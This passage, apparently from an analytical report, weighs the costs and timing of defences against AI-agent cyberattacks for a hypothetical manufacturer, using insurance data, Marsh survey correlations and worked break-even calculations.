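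Cyber insurance prices, by contrast, fell for an eighth straight quarter in early 2026, even though American insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to losses, rose from 48.7% to 53% in 2025 (Hinton, 2026, *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*). Moody's made a similar observation in September (Recamara, 2026, *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*). A cheap policy is not evidence that a company's risk is low, because insurers compete for customers and most of this data predates the autumn. Prices can also rise quickly, as they did in 2021 after a surge in ransomware.

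The terms of cyber insurance matter as much as its price. Sanjose (2026), in *Cyberattack tactics are outpacing what renewal forms ask*, warns that clients may not have the cover they think they have, because the way ransomware gets in has changed. Insurers are also discussing whether ordinary cyber policies should cover attacks that use AI. The head of cyber at the insurer HSB argues that they should, because these attacks can't really be separated from other cyberattacks (Snape, 2026, *You can’t really separate them*). Separating them would also cause disputes over claims, since investigators often can't tell whether an intruder used an agent.

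### Do prepared organisations do better?

Marsh compared companies' answers about their security with their insurance claims. Companies that regularly ran exercises were 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event, according to *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025). Companies with phishing-resistant sign-in were 9% less likely to suffer a breach than those with other multi-factor sign-in. Each 25% increase in the share of computers with endpoint detection was associated with a further 10% decrease in the likelihood of a breach.

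These are correlations, and Marsh sells insurance and advice. Rehearsing the response to a breach also isn't an obvious way to prevent one. Marsh says planning encourages good habits and stronger controls, but well-run companies may simply be more likely to hold exercises.

An invented example shows how much that could matter. Suppose exercises have no effect at all. Well-run companies have an 8% chance of a serious event each year, and badly run ones have a 10% chance. If 80% of the companies that hold exercises are well run, but only 20% of the others are, the averages are

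$$0.8 \times 8\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 8.4\%, \qquad 0.2 \times 8\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 9.6\%.$$

The companies that hold exercises then appear 12.5% safer, which is almost all of the effect Marsh reported. A prepared company may also contain an incident so cheaply that it never makes a claim. That would be a real benefit, but claims data would show it as no incident at all.

Comparisons between companies can also make preparation look less effective than it is. Marsh found that the British retailers with the biggest security budgets did not always recover fastest (Hinton, 2026, *Most UK Retailers Hit By Cyber Disruption Say They Overspend On Cyber*), but those retailers may have the most complicated systems to restore.

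There is still a case for exercises despite these doubts, because they are cheap. If a company had a 10% yearly chance of losing €2 million, a 13% reduction in its expected loss would be worth €26,000 a year. A €5,000 exercise would be worth holding even if only a fifth of that reduction were real.

### What early building costs

In Marsh's retail survey, 64% of the companies that had suffered a major disruption the year before said they were overinvesting in cyber resilience, and 14% said they were underinvesting. Darren Pidwell of the retailer Kingfisher said that "cost didn't seem to be an issue" after the attacks of 2025, and questioned whether retailers had understood their risks before spending. According to Hinton, Marsh thinks retailers spent too little on recovering accounts, knowing what equipment they have, and controlling suppliers' access. The 64% figure reflects companies' opinions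 of their own spending, though, and security that works can look wasteful because nothing happens.

Tools for agent security may also become obsolete sooner than most other tools. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and later let the company restore it for a limited group of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). A defence that relied on that model could have stopped working as soon as access ended. Standards for agent identity are unfinished, so a company that builds a complete identity system now may have to rebuild part of it.

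Choosing a product also takes time. A co-founder of the security firm Armadin says in Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* (2026) that security leaders are overwhelmed by the number of products that promise to prepare them for autonomous attacks. If the manufacturer's only IT employee spends two days a week comparing and tuning such products, they lose 40% of their time for patching and everything else. Reacting to every alarm also takes time away from that work. Sabin reports that during the PHP emergency, Armadin's own analysts spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which didn't work.

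Restrictions also make agents less useful. In Johnson (2026), *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, former CISA official Matt Hartman accepts that controls on agents involve "trade-offs in capability and speed". For the manufacturer, the trade-off might be small. Suppose its purchasing agent saves a clerk 40 hours a month, and checking the agent's draft orders would use up 15 of those hours. At €30 an hour, the checking would cost €450 a month. A company whose agents answer thousands of customers a day would lose far more by having people check every reply.

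### The case for waiting

The best argument for waiting is that the most useful defences aren't specific to AI, and AI-specific products will probably be better and cheaper in a year. Attackers have used automation for decades, and MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) describes AI attacks as a continuation of that trend. It adds that every attack involving AI makes headlines while ordinary phishing doesn't, so a company that follows the news will spend too much on the wrong threat. The experts in Johnson's article likewise think established controls can largely contain the danger from agents.

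Waiting also lets a company learn from other buyers' mistakes, and prices may fall. The analyst quoted by MSSP Alert expects that if AI cut the time analysts spend on each alert by 30% to 40%, providers would turn the saving into extra capacity or better-paid work. But competition might lead them to pass some of it on to customers.

MalwareTech and Johnson both wrote in September, before the busiest weeks of the autumn. Their advice about what to buy has held up better than any suggestion that there is plenty of time, because attackers that autumn mostly used familiar methods against more targets.

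The case for waiting therefore applies to new AI detection products, fully automated response, a large permanent team and any long contract. It doesn't apply to passkeys, patching, spending limits or deciding who may disconnect a server, because a new model won't make those obsolete.

A company that needs a new product now can still limit the risk by signing a shorter contract. Suppose a detector costs €60,000 for three years, or €24,000 a year with annual renewal, and has a 40% chance of becoming useless after the first year. With annual renewal, the expected cost is

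$$€24{,}000 + 0.6 \times €48{,}000 = €52{,}800.$$

The annual contract costs 20% more per year but is €7,200 cheaper on average.

### A worked decision

Suppose the manufacturer is deciding when to build the whole capability. All the figures in this example are invented. The work takes nine months, and the company expects two months' warning before a dangerous period begins. If it waits for the warning, it will be exposed for seven months. In each of those months it has a 3% chance of a €2 million loss, 60% of which the capability would prevent. The expected cost of being late is

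$$0.03 \times €2{,}000{,}000 \times 0.60 = €36{,}000 \text{ a month},$$

or €252,000 over seven months. If the company starts seven months earlier, it pays for seven extra months of a capability that costs €20,000 a month to run, or €140,000. Building early is then €112,000 cheaper on average.

The decision changes when the monthly chance falls below

$$\frac{€20{,}000}{0.60 \times €2{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.7\%.$$

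The number of exposed months doesn't affect this break-even point, because it multiplies both the loss and the running cost. A longer lead time makes the wrong choice more expensive but doesn't change which choice is better.

The average also differs from what the company will probably experience. At 3% a month, there is an 81% chance that nothing happens in seven months, in which case the late builder saves €140,000 and appears to have been right. One company's outcome is therefore poor evidence about whether waiting was sensible.

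If the company finishes early and the dangerous period begins later than expected, it pays €20,000 for each extra month of waiting. If there were no risk at all during the wait, the €112,000 advantage would be gone after 5.6 months. If there were still a 1% monthly chance of a loss, the capability would save €12,000 a month, reducing the net cost to €8,000 a month, and the advantage would last 14 months.

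#### Is 3% a month realistic?

A 3% monthly chance is 31% a year, and the break-even point is 18% a year. By comparison, American insurers received 56,323 cyber claims on 5.84 million policies in 2025, according to regulators' figures in Hinton. That is roughly one claim a year for every 100 policies, and most claims are probably for much less than €2 million. Claims rose by 20% but policies rose by 33%, so claims per policy fell by about 10%.

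This average is too low for some companies. It may include many small firms with little to steal, it leaves out victims who never claim, and it predates the wave of agent attacks. But the manufacturer would need a reason to think its risk is about 19 times the average before spending €20,000 a month. An exposed supplier portal and an agent that can change bank details might be such a reason, though fixing those two problems would be much cheaper than building everything.

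#### Split the capability into parts

The calculation treats the capability as a single purchase. Suppose instead that half of its benefit comes from steps that cost €500 a month in staff time, such as cutting permissions, limiting spending and letting the employee on duty disconnect the portal. The other half comes from monitoring and staff that cost €19,500.

| Part | Monthly cost | Loss it would prevent | Break-even chance per month |
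|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap steps | €500 | €600,000 | 0.08% |
| Everything else | €19,500 | €600,000 | 3.25% |
| Both together | €20,000 | €1,200,000 | 1.7% |

At a 3% monthly chance, buying the whole package is better than buying nothing. But a company that has already taken the cheap steps would lose €1,500 a month on average by adding the rest. The cheap steps break even at a chance of about 1% a year, close to the rate of insurance claims. A supplier that quotes the benefit of the whole package therefore gives its customer the wrong comparison.

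### Small firms and simultaneous attacks

The formula's result changes greatly with the size of the loss or the availability of help. The figures below are also invented.

| Situation | Monthly cost | Possible loss | Share preventable | Break-even chance per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm with its own team | €20,000 | €150,000 | 60% | 22% |
| Small firm with a shared service | €500 | €150,000 | 40% | 0.8% |
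| Manufacturer in a surge, able to respond alone | €20,000 | €3 million | 60% | 1.1% |
| Manufacturer in a surge, whose provider can't come | €20,000 | €3 million | 20% | 3.3% |

A small firm should almost never build its own team. It might reasonably pay more for a shared service than the average loss alone would justify, because a loss of €150,000 could close the business. Experts in Axios' June article say small firms don't need the most advanced AI models either. High usage costs and changing access rules put those models out of reach for most of these firms anyway.

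When many companies are attacked at once, victims wait longer for help and lose more, so the manufacturer's possible loss in the table rises from €2 million to €3 million. This makes a capability that works without outside help more valuable, and one that depends on a busy provider less valuable just when the company needs it.

No security team can prevent every loss from a large attack. Hinton mentions a haulier that lost £390,000 in the month after the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. If the attack didn't affect the haulier's own systems, better monitoring would not have reduced that loss, but a cash reserve or more customers would have helped.

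Insurance can cover part of a loss that a company can't prevent, but Marsh found that 67% of its UK clients had bought too little cover for a loss expected only once in 100 years. Large companies should also consider the size of incidents as well as their number, because their insurance claims have become less frequent but more expensive (Geller, 2026, *Large businesses’ cybersecurity insurance claims are now less frequent but more expensive*). If losses become half as likely but twice as large, the average loss over time stays the same, but a company faces twice the damage when one occurs.

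### What to do now, and what to wait for

The steps worth taking under any forecast are cheap, easy to reverse and also useful against human attackers. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* lists tighter rules on access to data, better identity management and better handling of vulnerabilities. The manufacturer can also set a daily spending limit for its agents, test a way to disable them, run a short exercise and ask its response provider about waiting times. If attacks by agents turned out to be a passing problem, the company would have lost very little.

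The more expensive steps can wait for a signal, provided that the company decides in advance what each signal will lead it to do.

| Signal | What it changes | What to start |
|---|---|---|
| A department wants an agent to make payments | The possible loss | Monitoring and approval, before the agent gets access |
| A supplier with access to the company's network reports an agent-driven intrusion | The monthly chance | Night cover from an outside provider |
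| A repeat exercise still takes more than three hours | The share of the loss that the cheap steps prevent | Automatic isolation of selected machines |
| The response provider won't promise a start time | Help available in a surge | A contract with a second provider, or paid on-call staff |
| Freely downloadable models start beating the UK institute's hardest test network | The skill of ordinary attackers | Recruitment and wider monitoring |
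| The main standards for agent identity settle | The risk of buying something obsolete | A permanent identity system |

Headlines about the total number of attacks are poor signals because a company can't tell how many were serious or involved organisations like itself. Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) reports more incidents among businesses, but the timing alone doesn't show that AI caused the rise. A rise in the severe cases that Rapid7 counts separately would be more informative. Insurance prices probably respond too slowly, as they were still falling while losses rose.

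Some companies have already had one of these signals. For example, a manufacturer whose provider turned away clients in October can look for a second provider without waiting for another signal.

Even a good signal may come less than nine months before the danger. The company can shorten the lead time by listing its agents, choosing a monitoring provider and agreeing a draft contract in advance. Suppose this cuts the lead time from nine months to six, and a signal then raises the estimated monthly chance of a loss to 5%. The expensive part of the capability would prevent €30,000 of losses a month on average and cost €19,500 a month, so having it three months sooner would be worth €31,500.
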